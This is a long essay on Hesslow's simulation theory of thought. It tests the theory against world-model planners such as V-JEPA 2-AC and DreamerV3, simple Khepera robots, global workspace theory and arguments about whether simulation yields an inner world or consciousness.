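Since Hesslow's lecture slides class internal models with the homunculus theories, a planner with a world model might seem to fail at once.

V-JEPA 2-AC does fail, because its predictor is a separate network that the researchers added to an already trained encoder. The predictor has about 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the encoder has about a billion. The predictor's output goes only back into the predictor or into a calculation of the distance to the goal, neither of which responds to it as a perception. MuZero also predicts with a separate network, which *MiniZero* (2023) describes as a "surrogate environment simulator".

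The separation goes further when the simulator is a tool that the agent calls. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) compares human foresight with that of agents given such a tool, and reports that current agents use it poorly. The agent has to decide when to run the simulator and then interpret the result. Hesslow wanted to avoid this arrangement, in which one party runs the simulation and inspects it.

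The division is less clear in DreamerV3, because the network that updates the agent's memory runs during the real game as well as in rollouts. Much of the simulator is therefore part of the agent's ordinary perception, and a rollout adds only a small network to compensate for the missing image.

Dreamer 4 combines the two even more closely, because its agent is the world model itself with added outputs for actions and rewards. In a rollout, one large network produces both the next state and the information the policy uses to pick the next action.

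In Hesslow's own scheme, the nerve fibres from the frontal lobes to the sensory cortex only make predictions, so he could hardly object to another part that does the same. If any added predictor counted as a separate simulator, these fibres would too. It is more reasonable to require that the prediction arise in the system that perceives and have its usual effects there. Dreamer comes close to meeting this requirement, but V-JEPA 2-AC does not.

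The Sokoban agent comes closest, because nobody gave it a component for prediction. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them guide its actions, whatever mechanism makes the predictions. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the better their probes could read a plan from the network's activity, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time to think. This suggests that it uses the extra time to plan.

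It is less certain that the agent evaluates alternatives, although it sometimes seems to drop a route that will not work. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their similar network does not produce several plans and then choose the one with the highest predicted value. It might just keep improving a single plan. Hesslow's theory could fit either case, since a bad imagined result is supposed to weaken the action that led to it even if the agent compares no alternatives.

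Networks may develop simulation only when their task requires it. *The emergence of visual simulation in task-optimized recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on a visual prediction task came to simulate future states only when the task varied a lot. That fits the 2005 robot, which could manage its regular circuit with something like a step counter. It also suggests looking for simulation without a simulator in agents whose environments vary, unlike Sokoban, where the rules never change.

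### Whether a code can be a perception

The hardest question is whether a latent state can be a simulated perception if nothing turns it into an image. The nurse "sees" the lifts, while the planner has a list of numbers. Hamrick notes that these numbers often do not correspond to anything as recognisable as a position or an angle.

The missing image matters less than it seems to, because DreamerV3's policy also receives only a latent state when it plays the real game. Hesslow does not require a picture in the nurse's case either, only activity like that of perceiving.

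Planning does not depend on images either. *VJEPA* (2026) cites work in which planners that never reconstruct what they observe match or outperform planners that do, especially when rewards are rare or absent. A probing study cited in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes its latent states informative about actions. But these results do not settle whether such states are perceptions, because a state can be useful without being one.

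On a liberal reading, a predicted state counts as a perception if it enters the system where a real perception would and prompts the same response. MuZero easily meets this standard, although its hidden states only have to yield the right moves, rewards and values. They need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board, match the true state of the game or have any particular meaning.

This reading is too broad to be of much use to Hesslow. It would admit the step counter in the 2005 robot, because the robot turned at the right moment, and even an internal signal that meant only "turn right now". His second assumption would then add nothing to the claim that one imagined step leads to the next, and the brain scans he cites to support it would be irrelevant.

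A strict reading requires the predicted state to resemble sensory activity. For a machine, the obvious comparison is with its own activity when it perceives the real thing. V-JEPA 2-AC's training aims at exactly this, by making the following distance as small as possible:

‖predicted latent state − encoder's latent state for the next real image‖₁

This is close to a formula for Hesslow's third assumption, and DreamerV3's training has a similar aim. Both can therefore pass the strict test without a decoder, while MuZero's design doesn't ensure that it passes. V-JEPA 2-AC does best on this criterion, although it does worst on chaining and on having a separate simulator.

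Predicted states may not resemble real ones even when that is the aim, particularly late in a rollout, when errors have built up. Researchers could check this with cross-decoding, which they already use to study mental imagery. They would train a classifier to recognise an object, such as a cup, from the latent states of real images, then test it on states predicted one step ahead, five steps ahead and so on. The step at which it failed would show how long the planner's "perceptions" continued to resemble real ones.

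An even stricter reading would also require the layout of the sensory cortex, where neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring cells. Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, argues that ordinary latent states lose this layout, so predicted objects can "teleport". He built a world model in which each point could affect only the points around it, and compared it with a model that compressed each scene into 32 numbers. Both models received three frames showing a ball and then predicted its flight without further input. The ball jumped more than three pixels between frames in 15.4% of the compressed model's sequences and in none of the spatial model's.

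Nunley then trained policies to catch a falling ball with a jointed arm, entirely inside each model, and tested them on the real physics of the task. Policies from the spatial model caught 81.5% of the balls and those from the compressed model 46.0%, compared with 89.0% for policies trained on the real physics. The two models had predicted the arm task about equally well on the usual measure, so the layout seems to have helped in a way this measure doesn't capture. Nunley considers his model an emulator in Grush's sense. He says its representation has the same geometric form as the world, whereas latent-space models describe the world.

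The result gives good reason to care about layout, but the compressed model follows a 2018 design, and the tasks were simple and two-dimensional. Some current latent states also keep a rough layout instead of being bare lists. V-JEPA 2's encoder turns an image into a 16 by 16 grid of positions with 1,408 numbers at each, although its predictor can connect distant positions directly. The Sokoban agent's layers match the board square by square, and Nunley suggests that networks of its type may share the advantages of his own. But Bush's team read from those squares where the agent and the boxes would go. On the strict reading, these plans would count as simulated perception only if the activity for a box that the agent plans to push onto a square resembled the activity for a box that it sees there.

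Requiring a map seems stricter than Hesslow's account, since he counts areas that respond to faces and objects as sensory. It is fairer to test whether a rollout resembles the agent's own perceptual activity, because that test can apply to a brain or a planner without assuming that they are built alike.

Even then, the resemblance should not have to be complete. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) compared several models of how people plan in a grid and predict how objects will move. The model that best predicted what people later remembered added details to the scene only when the simulation needed them. The nurse may likewise imagine the lift doors without the notices beside them, so a test that required simulating the whole corridor would rule out her simulation as well as the machine's.

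## The argument that simulation produces an inner world

Hesslow holds that anything that simulates perception will have an inner world as a result, so it matters whether a planner's predicted states count as perceptions. He proposes no extra mechanism. Once the nurse's brain has simulated seeing the lifts, it doesn't have to do anything more to make them appear to her.

Hesslow gave the argument in a few sentences towards the end of his 2002 and 2012 papers. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

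1. To perceive something is to have a certain kind of activity in one's perceptual system.
2. Simulation produces activity of the same kind, with nothing outside to cause it.
3. So a creature that simulates perceives things that are not there, or does something very similar.
4. To have an inner world is to do this.
5. So any creature that simulates has an inner world.

The second step is one of his three assumptions. He leaves the first unstated, but the argument needs it.

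Hesslow's conclusion became more cautious over time. In 2002 he wrote that simulation inevitably brings the experience of an inner world. In 2012 he called the appearance of an inner world an "unavoidable consequence" of simulation, explaining that a simulating creature can do "something that resembles acting and perceiving" without dealing with the outside world. The later version is easier to defend, because a system might do something that resembles perceiving without experiencing anything. But for the same reason, it does less to explain why the lifts seem to be there when the nurse imagines them.

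On either version, the inner world has no function of its own. Asked in his slides what it is for, Hesslow answers that it inevitably follows from simulation. The nurse benefits from the simulation itself, which lets her discover a locked door before she walks to it.

### Mirrors and televisions

Philosophers have long asked what mental objects, such as the lifts the nurse pictures, could be made of. Hesslow replies that "they do not need to exist in order to be visible". We can see people in a mirror or on a television without supposing that the glass contains a special kind of person. We see them because the mirror or screen sends our eyes a pattern of light much like the one real people would send. Similarly, parts of the nurse's brain can produce a pattern of activity in her visual cortex like the one real lifts would cause. She pictures the lifts by simulating the act of seeing them,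 which doesn't require mental lifts for her to look at.

This is a good answer to the puzzle about mental objects. Hesslow also mentions phantom pain in his slides, which may be the better comparison. A reflection still depends on a real person, while someone can feel pain in a foot that no longer exists and so cannot be injured.

Both comparisons, however, start with someone who can already see or feel. A mirror in an empty room reflects the same light, but nobody sees anything in it. So the comparison explains how the nurse, who can already see, sees lifts that aren't there, but it doesn't explain why activity in her visual cortex amounts to seeing. It also suggests a viewer in front of a screen, which is the homunculus that Hesslow wants to avoid. *Human Consciousness* likens consciousness to virtual reality, which would suit him better because a participant in virtual reality acts in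 it rather than only watching, as a theatre audience does.

Mirrors also show much more detail than imagination does. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* describes a study in which people imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. The researchers then asked them whether they had imagined details such as the ball's colour and the person's clothes. Most people had not imagined most of them. A mirror can't reflect a ball that has no particular colour, so imagining a ball differs from seeing one in more than whether the ball is there. Hesslow can accept this, because the nurse's next covert action doesn't depend on such details. But it means that simulated perception only partly resembles real perception, and he doesn't say how much resemblance an inner world requires.

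### A robot with an inner world

Nothing in the five steps is specific to people. Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007), in *The inner world of a simple robot*, applied the argument to the simulated Khepera that had driven round its circuit with its sensor off. They thought there was at least a prima facie case that this robot had an inner world in the same sense that humans do. After considering objections, they concluded that the robot was extremely simple, but that one could easily improve it, without adding new principles, until it became "intuitively reasonable" to say it had an inner world.

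In the same year, Hesslow and Jirenhed went further in *Must Machines Be Zombies?* (2007), a paper for a symposium on AI and consciousness. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experiences. Hesslow and Jirenhed argue that the simple robot already has the core of an inner world. They conclude that this robot, or a more elaborate one that works on the same basic principles, has both an inner world and "subjective experience in the same sense as humans".

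The journal paper is about an inner world, and its conclusion is partly about what we would find it reasonable to say. The symposium paper makes a much stronger claim by adding subjective experience, but the claim contains an "or", so it would still be true if only the extended robot had experiences.

The symposium paper describes an inner world as a prerequisite for consciousness in a machine. A robot could meet that prerequisite and still have no subjective experience. If having an inner world already includes having experiences, then showing that the robot simulates is not enough to show that it has an inner world. Either way, Hesslow and Jirenhed need a further reason to think that the robot experiences its simulation.

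### Why not any causal chain?

When the Khepera drives blind, one set of numbers leads to the next, as one falling domino knocks over another. Nobody thinks a row of dominoes has an inner world, and in his slides Hesslow asks why the robot is not "merely a causal chain" too. He also asks why other internal events don't count as inner worlds. The robot's battery running down and the nurse digesting her lunch are also chains of events inside a system.

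The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because on Hesslow's account the nurse's thinking is also a causal chain. He has to explain what makes some chains special, and he needs the same explanation to answer the second objection.

His answer depends on his view of what it is to see something real. He says that when a person sees a ball, it can prompt many behaviours, such as describing it, pointing to it, reaching for it or drawing it, but the brain does not create an image of it. The Khepera could do very little about a rod except change the speed of its wheels. So Hesslow asks us to suppose that it could respond differently to different inputs, and in many ways to the same one, for instance by describing an obstacle in words or drawing it. He then asks us to suppose that it could do the same when the obstacle was only simulated. It would be natural to say that this robot had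 an obstacle in its inner world, although we had only added more responses of the kind it already had.

This rules out dominoes and digestion. A domino can only fall, and digesting her lunch doesn't prepare the nurse to draw it or point to it. It also rules out the original Khepera, or at least makes it a very poor example, which may be why Hesslow and Jirenhed rely on the improved version.

It is less clear that being able to draw a simulated obstacle has anything to do with experience. DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own world model, has a decoder that can turn its predicted states into pictures. Unlike the robot Hesslow had in mind, the agent doesn't choose to draw them, but people can still look at a picture of a wall that the system has only predicted. The picture gives us good reason to say that the prediction is about a wall, but much less reason to think that a wall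 appears to DreamerV3. If the extended robot seems to have an inner world, this may be because we can tell what its internal states are about, not because we have learned anything about its experiences.

Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2018), another group with links to Lund, define an inner world more broadly than Hesslow does in *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, as an organism's perceptions and imaginations together. They also use different criteria to decide which systems have one, requiring at least two abilities that psychologists test in infants. One is object permanence, the understanding that a toy under a pillow still exists. The other is passing the "A-not-B" test, in which an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under box A and then, in full view, hides it under box B. Infants typically still look under A at seven to ten months but normally look under B from twelve months.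 The blind Khepera could not attempt this test.

Balkenius and colleagues agree with Hesslow and Jirenhed that consciousness requires an inner world. But they think that sensations, such as colours and pains, come first, and that even simple organisms have them. Perception comes next, and imagination last. On this view, experience does not arise from simulation, since an organism has sensations before it can imagine anything. Passing both tests would show that a robot could keep track of hidden objects, but not that it had sensations.

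### Two meanings of "perceive"

"Perceive" can mean to process something or to experience it. The nurse processes the sight of the lifts if her visual system detects them and lets her act on them. She experiences them if there is something it is like for her to see them.

If "perceiving" means processing information, the first step of the argument is hard to deny, and the cross-decoding studies cited in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* are good evidence for the second. But then the conclusion is only that the nurse's brain processes information partly as if the lifts were there. The argument can show that she experiences an inner world only if "perceiving" means experiencing, and the first step is then the claim that activity in the perceptual system is always experienced.

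*Beyond self-report* notes that people with blindsight can use vision to guide what they do without any visual experience, which suggests that visual processing is not enough to produce experience. Most brain scans of imagery do not help connect processing with experience. Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, points out that most imagery experiments, including the most famous ones, did not take into account what participants experienced. He argues that we should stop treating imagery as conscious by definition.

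Hesslow has a good reply, at least for the nurse, and it does not require all perceptual activity to be conscious. When she stands in front of the real lifts, awake and with a healthy brain, she sees them consciously. The same perceptual activity should also be conscious when her brain produces it from within. Hesslow can say this without knowing what makes the activity conscious.

Dreams support this reply, because they show that the brain can produce vivid visual experience while the eyes are shut. Even people with aphantasia experience images in their dreams, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*. *Human Consciousness* argues that dreams are a poor model for waking experience because the dreaming brain is in a very different state. That is a reason not to assume that the nurse's imagined lifts are like dreamed ones, but dreams still show that experience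 can come from within.

The reply works only if the copy is good enough. Brogaard and Gatzia (2017), in *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate*, describe patients who lost their mental imagery after a brain injury but could still perceive normally, and others with the opposite problem. They take this as evidence that imagery and perception depend on partly different functions and brain structures. Hesslow could explain some of these cases by a single system with two inputs. An injury might cut the visual cortex off from the frontal lobes but leave its connection with the eyes intact, or the reverse. To test this, researchers would have to check whether each patient's injury damaged a connection or the visual areas themselves.

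Hesslow also claims that simulation *inevitably* produces an inner world, so one clear case of simulated perception without experience would refute the claim. Weber and colleagues may have found such cases when they reconstructed remembered stripes from the visual cortex of people with little or no imagery. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes another possible case, from a study by Cabbai and colleagues. People with aphantasia listened to evocative sounds, such as a cat meowing. The researchers could decode sensory information from the listeners' primary visual cortex, even though they experienced no image. When people with aphantasia deliberately tried to imagine something, decoding was no better than chance.

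The result for deliberate imagery fits Hesslow's view, because people who do not simulate a perception should not experience one. The result for sounds fits less well. He could reply that a program only has to tell patterns of activity apart, which it can do even if none of them closely resembles the activity of seeing. He could also say that the researchers examined the wrong area. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports the view of Bartolomeo and colleagues that the left fusiform gyrus matters more for visual imagery than the early visual cortex.

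Both replies are reasonable, but Hesslow cannot use them every time someone finds brain activity without an image. If he counted activity as simulated perception only when people reported an image, his claim would be true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to decide how closely the activity must resemble that of seeing, and in which brain areas, before asking people whether they had experienced an image.

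### Whether the robot simulated perception

The second step of the argument is doubtful for the Khepera robot in particular. In a 2005 paper with Ziemke, Hesslow and Jirenhed left open whether the robot simulated perception at all, because its self-generated inputs were so unlike its real ones. In 2007 the two described it as a robot in which perception could be simulated.

This mismatch also causes trouble for the extended robot. Suppose someone taught the Khepera to draw rods from its real sensor readings and then switched off the sensor. It would have to draw from inputs quite different from those it had learned on, so it would probably draw the wrong thing, even while it steered correctly. It would therefore be unclear whether its inner world contained rods.

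Ziemke and colleagues noted that the inputs could not have been completely arbitrary, and that the resemblance was somewhat greater in the hidden units. But the resemblance only had to be good enough for steering, and drawing a rod would require a closer one.

A better reply is to choose another robot, the e-puck that Svensson and colleagues used. It had a memory, and its predictions did resemble its real readings. If it had learned to draw what its sensors detected, it would have had a good chance of drawing what it simulated. Hesslow's three assumptions do not mention this kind of memory, but it is so common in brains and networks that adding it hardly seems to introduce a new fundamental principle. The mismatch therefore counts against Hesslow and Jirenhed's choice of example, not against their argument.

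### Whether the robot had any experience to reproduce

Even if a robot's predictions matched its real sensor readings exactly, we still wouldn't know whether it had experiences. The argument would show only that its state with the sensor off was like its state with the sensor on. This is enough for the nurse, because we already know that she sees the real lifts consciously. With the robot, we don't know whether there is anything it is like to detect a real rod. If there isn't, there is nothing it is like to simulate detecting one either. The argument can therefore show that a system experiences its simulations only if we already know that it experiences its perceptions.

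*Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point about the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a computer feeds a living brain perfectly simulated sensations. We readily accept that the brain would keep having experiences, but it was already conscious, and the computer has only replaced the source of its input. The thought experiment therefore does not show that a simulation could be conscious.

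A critic could even use the robot to argue against Hesslow. *Human Consciousness* argues that if simple robots have no conscious experience, and researchers can build a proposed mechanism of perception into a simple robot, then that mechanism cannot explain consciousness. The argument is aimed at a different theory but applies equally well to simulation. Hesslow and Jirenhed would reject its premise, since whether simple robots have experiences is what they are arguing about. Both sides can agree that the robot simulates and still disagree about whether simulation is enough to give it experiences, so building the robot does not settle the dispute.

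Hesslow's best reply is to deny that the nurse has anything a suitably extended robot would lack. He comes close to this in his slides, when he discusses a person who sees a ball and prepares several responses to it. Hesslow asks at what point the person became conscious, and answers, "It didn't!" He seems to mean that the process consisted only of the responses and the simulated perceptions they evoked, with no moment at which experience joined it. He calls these simulated perceptions an "echo in the brain". Because of this echo, the person can answer yes when asked, "Did you see the ball?"

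If being conscious of a ball consists only of this, a robot that could also report what it had detected and simulated would be conscious in the same sense as a person. That would support the conclusion of *Must Machines Be Zombies?*, but Hesslow's three assumptions do not establish this view of human consciousness. Someone who thinks the nurse's experience of a ball involves more than her responses, their echo and her reports will still doubt that the robot experiences anything, however well it can describe or draw.

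## Whether it is a theory of consciousness

Hesslow and Jirenhed attributed subjective experience to a simple robot, or to an improved version of it. Only a theory of consciousness could support that claim. Such a theory has to say what separates conscious processes from unconscious ones, and some philosophers also want it to explain why there is any experience at all.

People who have to spot two targets 100 to 500 milliseconds apart often miss the second, an effect known as the attentional blink. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, describes how the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues explain it. Local areas of the brain go on processing the second target, but the first has already taken over the long-range connections between areas, so information about the second can't reach the areas responsible for memory and report. Their theory gives a reason why people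 are conscious of only one target, even though both cause activity in the visual system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that explanations like this, however good, leave experience unexplained. His "easy" problems include explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, integrates information, controls behaviour and reports its own states. Each of these is a function that some mechanism performs. The hard problem is why experience accompanies these functions. Chalmers contrasts this with genetics. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It is no such mistake to accept an account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours and still ask why we experience them.

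In Scientific American (1995), Chalmers illustrated the point with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything about how brains process colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, someone might know every link in the nurse's simulated chain without knowing what it is like to picture the lifts.

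### What Hesslow claimed

Hesslow's earlier titles suggest that he was aiming to explain consciousness. His 2002 paper is called *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, and his 2007 symposium paper with Jirenhed is subtitled *Internal Simulation as a Mechanism for Machine Consciousness*. The title of his 2012 paper refers to cognition instead.

Hesslow's claims under these titles are more modest. The abstract of the 2002 paper presents a theory of "cognitive function" that can also explain the appearance of an inner world, and none of the theory's three assumptions mentions consciousness. In 2012 he wrote that there are several problems of consciousness, that many of them are beyond the reach of neuroscience for now, and that simulation can give plausible answers to "a couple of these problems". He then discussed what mental objects could be made of and how the inner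 world arises. His slides from the same year add two more problems, the function of the inner world and whether animals and robots can have one. He does not list the question of what makes a state conscious.

Hesslow may also have used the word "conscious" in the 2002 title only to pick out the familiar kind of thought that we can report, without promising to explain what makes it conscious. When he argued in 2012 that thinking needs no specialised brain structure, he moved from "conscious thought" to "cognitive function" as if they meant much the same thing.

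Hesslow's suggestion that unconscious steps could add up to an inner conversation supports this reading. If the steps are simulated speaking and hearing, simulation alone does not make them conscious. Perhaps the whole sequence is conscious although its steps are not, but Hesslow does not explain how.

Hesslow comes closest to the hard problem when he offers simulation as an answer to Chalmers's question about our "rich inner life", though he allows that Chalmers may mean more than the inner world. The surrounding text shows that Chalmers does mean more. Just before the question, Chalmers asks why we experience deep blue or middle C when our brains process sights and sounds. Both are perceptions of something outside, so they don't belong to the inner world in Hesslow's sense. Chalmers then asks why there is something it is like "to entertain a mental image", which explaining how the brain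 produces the image doesn't answer.

A critic might grant that the nurse simulates but still ask how she has an inner world. If having an inner world only means doing something that resembles perceiving, the critic has made the same mistake as the person who asks how DNA is a gene. If it means having experiences, the critic has asked a real question, and Hesslow's three assumptions do not answer it.

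Chalmers complains that papers on consciousness often begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of something easier. Hesslow is open to this charge, though less than most, because he says that he is answering only part of the question. Chalmers does not object to researchers who explain something else, as long as they say so clearly. He contrasts them with those who deny that anything remains to be explained once science has accounted for the functions. Hesslow's 2012 paper mostly takes the first approach. His slides lean towards the second where he asks when a person who saw a ball became conscious and answers that this never happened.

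### Simulation that nobody notices

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, built a system on the hypothesis but thought it incomplete. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006), he accepted that simulation might account for the content of conscious thought, but objected that it does not explain what distinguishes conscious from non-conscious activity in the brain. Hesslow can explain why the nurse is thinking of the lifts rather than the canteen, but not why she is conscious of the lifts.

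The objection has force because much simulation seems to go unnoticed. If all simulation were conscious, simulation itself would distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones. But reaching for a cup depends on predicting what the arm will feel, and people make thousands of such movements a day without experiencing the predictions. A person walking downstairs in the dark may not realize that she expected another step until her foot hits the floor too soon.

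Gamez points out that people can drive home from work with their attention on other things. He also quotes a more extreme case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patient fell silent mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure. The man's face went blank, but he picked up a cup of coffee, drank from it, touched a vase and walked to the door. Damasio had to call his name several times before he responded, looking perplexed. If every prepared action evokes its expected result, this man simulated the feel of the cup while apparently conscious of nothing, though he might have had experiences and forgotten them.

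Hesslow could reply that the predictions that guide movement arise in the cerebellum, so they are not simulated perceptions, which he defines as occurring in the sensory cortex. But he also holds that overt actions, like covert ones, evoke their probable consequences in the sensory cortex. So the cerebellum may account for some of the unnoticed predictions, but not for all those his theory implies.

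He has a better reply for successful predictions. When the nurse really walks to the ward doors, her simulated view of the lifts comes just before the real one and closely resembles it. The two might blend, so that she experiences the simulation as part of seeing the lifts, which would explain why she doesn't see them twice. The reply works less well for the driver, who may hardly notice the road he is both seeing and predicting. If neither the real perception nor the simulated one is conscious, something other than simulation must explain why he sometimes does notice the road.

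### Two loops and a workspace

Shanahan took the missing part from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to Baars, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain. They compete for access to a global workspace, sometimes in coalitions, and the winner broadcasts its information to all the others. On this theory, only the broadcast information is conscious. Shanahan likens the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network. In the brain it might consist of long-range nerve fibres and need not be in any one place.

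His design has two loops that run from perception to action and back. The outer loop passes through the world. The robot sees something, a motor area recommends a response, and the response changes what the robot sees. The inner loop, which is Hesslow's chain, stays inside the system. It takes the current view, predicts the view that would follow a recommended action, and uses this as the starting point for the next prediction.

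Each recommended action has a salience, which measures how strongly it is favoured for execution. A component modelled on the basal ganglia selects the action with the highest salience but blocks it until its salience passes a threshold, which gives the inner loop time to work. Another component, modelled on the amygdala, raises the action's salience if the predicted view is good and lowers it if the view is bad. If the salience passes the threshold, the robot carries out the action. If the salience falls, another action may take its place, and the inner loop starts again from the real view.

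Shanahan added the workspace to the inner loop. The workspace broadcasts the current view to several association areas, and each can respond with a prediction for a different action. The predictions then compete to become the next content of the workspace.

He tested the design on a simulated Khepera, the same type of robot that Hesslow's group had used, with a camera of 64 by 64 pixels. The controller had almost 40,000 artificial neurons and more than three million connections. The robot stood among three coloured cylinders but could see only the one straight ahead. Shanahan had set it up so that red was bad and blue was good. Faced with the green cylinder, one motor area recommended turning right, which would bring the red cylinder into view, and another recommended turning left, towards the blue one. Turning right had the higher salience at the start, so a robot that merely reacted would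 have turned right at once. In a typical run, this happened instead:

| Cycle | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
| 4 | The robot selects the right turn, but the veto holds it back |
| 7 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder; one association area predicts red and another predicts blue |
| 8 | The predicted red cylinder enters the workspace |
| 11–13 | "Punish" neurons fire, the salience of the right turn drops, and the robot selects the left turn |
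| 16 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder again |
| 20–22 | The predicted blue cylinder is in the workspace, "reward" neurons fire, and the veto on the left turn ends |
| 23 | The robot turns left until it sees the blue cylinder |

The episode took about 17 seconds, mainly because the software was slow. Shanahan compares the task to the one Tolman and Gleitman gave their rats, and his robot fills some gaps in Hesslow's account of how the rat avoided the dark box. The veto and the threshold determine whether a prepared action goes ahead, something Hesslow's notation does not specify. The falling salience of one turn also explains how the other is selected.

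The events at cycles 7 and 8 illustrate Shanahan's objection. Two association areas had each produced a predicted view, one of a red cylinder and one of a blue cylinder, by the same kind of mechanism and from the same broadcast. Only the red prediction entered the workspace, so on Baars's theory only that one was conscious at that point, although both were simulated perceptions. The blue prediction became conscious when it entered the workspace a dozen cycles later. If brains work this way, simulation does not inevitably produce an experience.

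In another test, Shanahan gave the system arbitrary associations between coloured shapes and no outside input. It moved through a series of stable states, with short bursts of change in between. The states were stable while the workspace was successfully broadcasting its content to the association areas. This is a simulated chain running by itself, and Shanahan suggests that conscious processing may also proceed in separate steps.

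The robot shows that the two theories can work together in one machine, as Shanahan set out to demonstrate, but it provides little evidence that brains combine them. A training script had supplied all the robot's associations, so it had not learned from experience what its turns would lead to. Only two actions were promising, and a much simpler program could have predicted both results and picked the better one, so the task didn't really need a workspace. Shanahan also admits that the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and can backtrack only crudely.

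He puts "conscious" in quotation marks when he applies it to the robot, mostly because its world and behaviour are so limited. He asks the reader to imagine a humanoid robot with 100,000 cortical regions instead of six, in a natural environment. He thinks it might be harder not to call that robot conscious, though he describes the scenario as "pure science fiction".

### What simulation adds to the workspace

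Without the links that predict the next view, the workspace in Shanahan's robot could still broadcast the green cylinder, so the robot would still be "conscious" of what it saw, but it could not look ahead. Without the workspace, a predicted view could still prompt the next action, as it did in the 2005 Khepera robot, but nothing would count as conscious. If Baars is right, then, neither consciousness nor simulation requires the other.

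Simulation can still explain what enters the workspace and in what order. Baars's principle of competition and broadcast does not by itself explain how lifts get into the nurse's workspace when she is standing on the ward, or why the basement corridor comes next. Hesslow's links from actions to perceptions explain both. They also show why it is useful to have one conscious content after another, because each imagined view can lead to the next and the nurse can react to it before she acts.

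Workspace theory may in turn fill a gap in the simulation hypothesis. The nurse could imagine far too many routes to consider each one, and Hesslow does not explain how she ignores most of them. Shanahan and Baars have argued that competition between many parallel processes lets a brain find what is relevant without examining every possibility in turn. That might explain which route the nurse imagines, though an example with only three cylinders is too small to be much of a test.

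Hesslow's own account includes something like broadcasting. In his improved robot, which could describe or draw a simulated obstacle, information about the obstacle would have to reach the parts that control speech, drawing and steering. This is close to Baars's broadcast, although Hesslow does not include competition for access or say that meeting this requirement makes a state conscious. If he had said so, he would have had an answer to Shanahan, but it would have depended on the simulated perception being available, not on its being simulated.

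In Scientific American, Chalmers proposes that experience occurs where, and only where, information is globally available for speech and action. He regards this as a law that connects brain processes with experience, not as an explanation of why they are connected. In his 1995 paper, he objects to Baars that even if the contents of experience are exactly the contents of the workspace, one can still ask why global accessibility should give rise to experience. The same question would arise about Shanahan's imaginary robot with 100,000 regions. Shanahan's addition therefore gives the simulation hypothesis a way to separate conscious from unconscious processes, but does not solve the hard problem.

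### Cotterill's infant and Holland's self-model

Cotterill claimed more for simulation than Hesslow did. He started to build CyberChild, a simulated infant, to find out which brain processes accompany consciousness. Gamez describes it as having simple muscles, a stomach, a bladder and pain receptors. Its blood sugar falls as it uses energy and rises when it drinks milk, and it "dies" if the level reaches zero. It can lift a bottle to its mouth, but its survival depends on letting a human operator know what it needs.

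Each area of CyberChild's network is named after a part of the brain and has twenty units. Connections from the premotor areas carry copies of motor commands to the areas that receive sensory signals, and Cotterill considered these connections vital to consciousness. Hesslow relies on a similar pathway to explain anticipation, but he does not limit the signal to a copy of the final command.

Shanahan's objection therefore applies to Cotterill as well. The brain is thought to keep copies of the commands for unnoticed movements too, so the copies can't be all that consciousness requires. Cotterill could agree and still call them vital, but he would need to say what else is required. He planned to look for behaviour associated with consciousness, such as the infant changing how it communicated with the operator, and to trace it to activity in the network. Even if this had worked, it would have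 linked the activity to behaviour and not directly to experience. In December 2006 he was still working on the infant's hippocampus.

Owen Holland and Rod Goodman approached the subject as engineers who wanted to build a conscious machine. In *Robots with internal models* (2003), they avoided defining consciousness too early but thought it had something to do with the operation of a sophisticated control system. According to Gamez, they had a simulated Khepera robot follow walls and avoid obstacles while a program sorted its sensor readings and movements into a few typical combinations. They could plot these combinations step by step to draw the map that the robot had in effect stored. The model could steer the robot, handle incomplete data and detect anomalies. They did not claim that the robot was conscious.

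Holland later gave a special role to the agent's model of itself. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) starts from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's suggestion in the 1940s that an organism could behave intelligently by carrying in its head a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions. Holland proposes splitting this into two interacting models, one of the world and one of the agent. His group built a robot, CRONOS, with a body modelled on human muscles and bones, and a simulated version, SIMNOS, as its internal model. They intended CRONOS to try out actions with SIMNOS before performing them.

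Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) summarise this view in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, a collective review of a book on the subject. On their reading, the self-model is conscious, and it interacts with the world model and takes it for the real world. This at least gives a way to tell which of the brain's many simulations are conscious, since only those would involve the self-model. A forward model that only predicts the feel of a cup might then run without experience.

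The nurse's simulated chain contains no separate model of the nurse. She is only implied, because each view is from where she would be standing and each covert action is one of hers. Hesslow would probably see Holland's self-model as another homunculus, a small agent in the head that looks at a small world. Holland could answer that the self-model is a mechanism, like SIMNOS, whose parts researchers can inspect. But if the robot's ordinary perception of the world does not explain its consciousness, it is hard to see why a model's "perception" of a model should.

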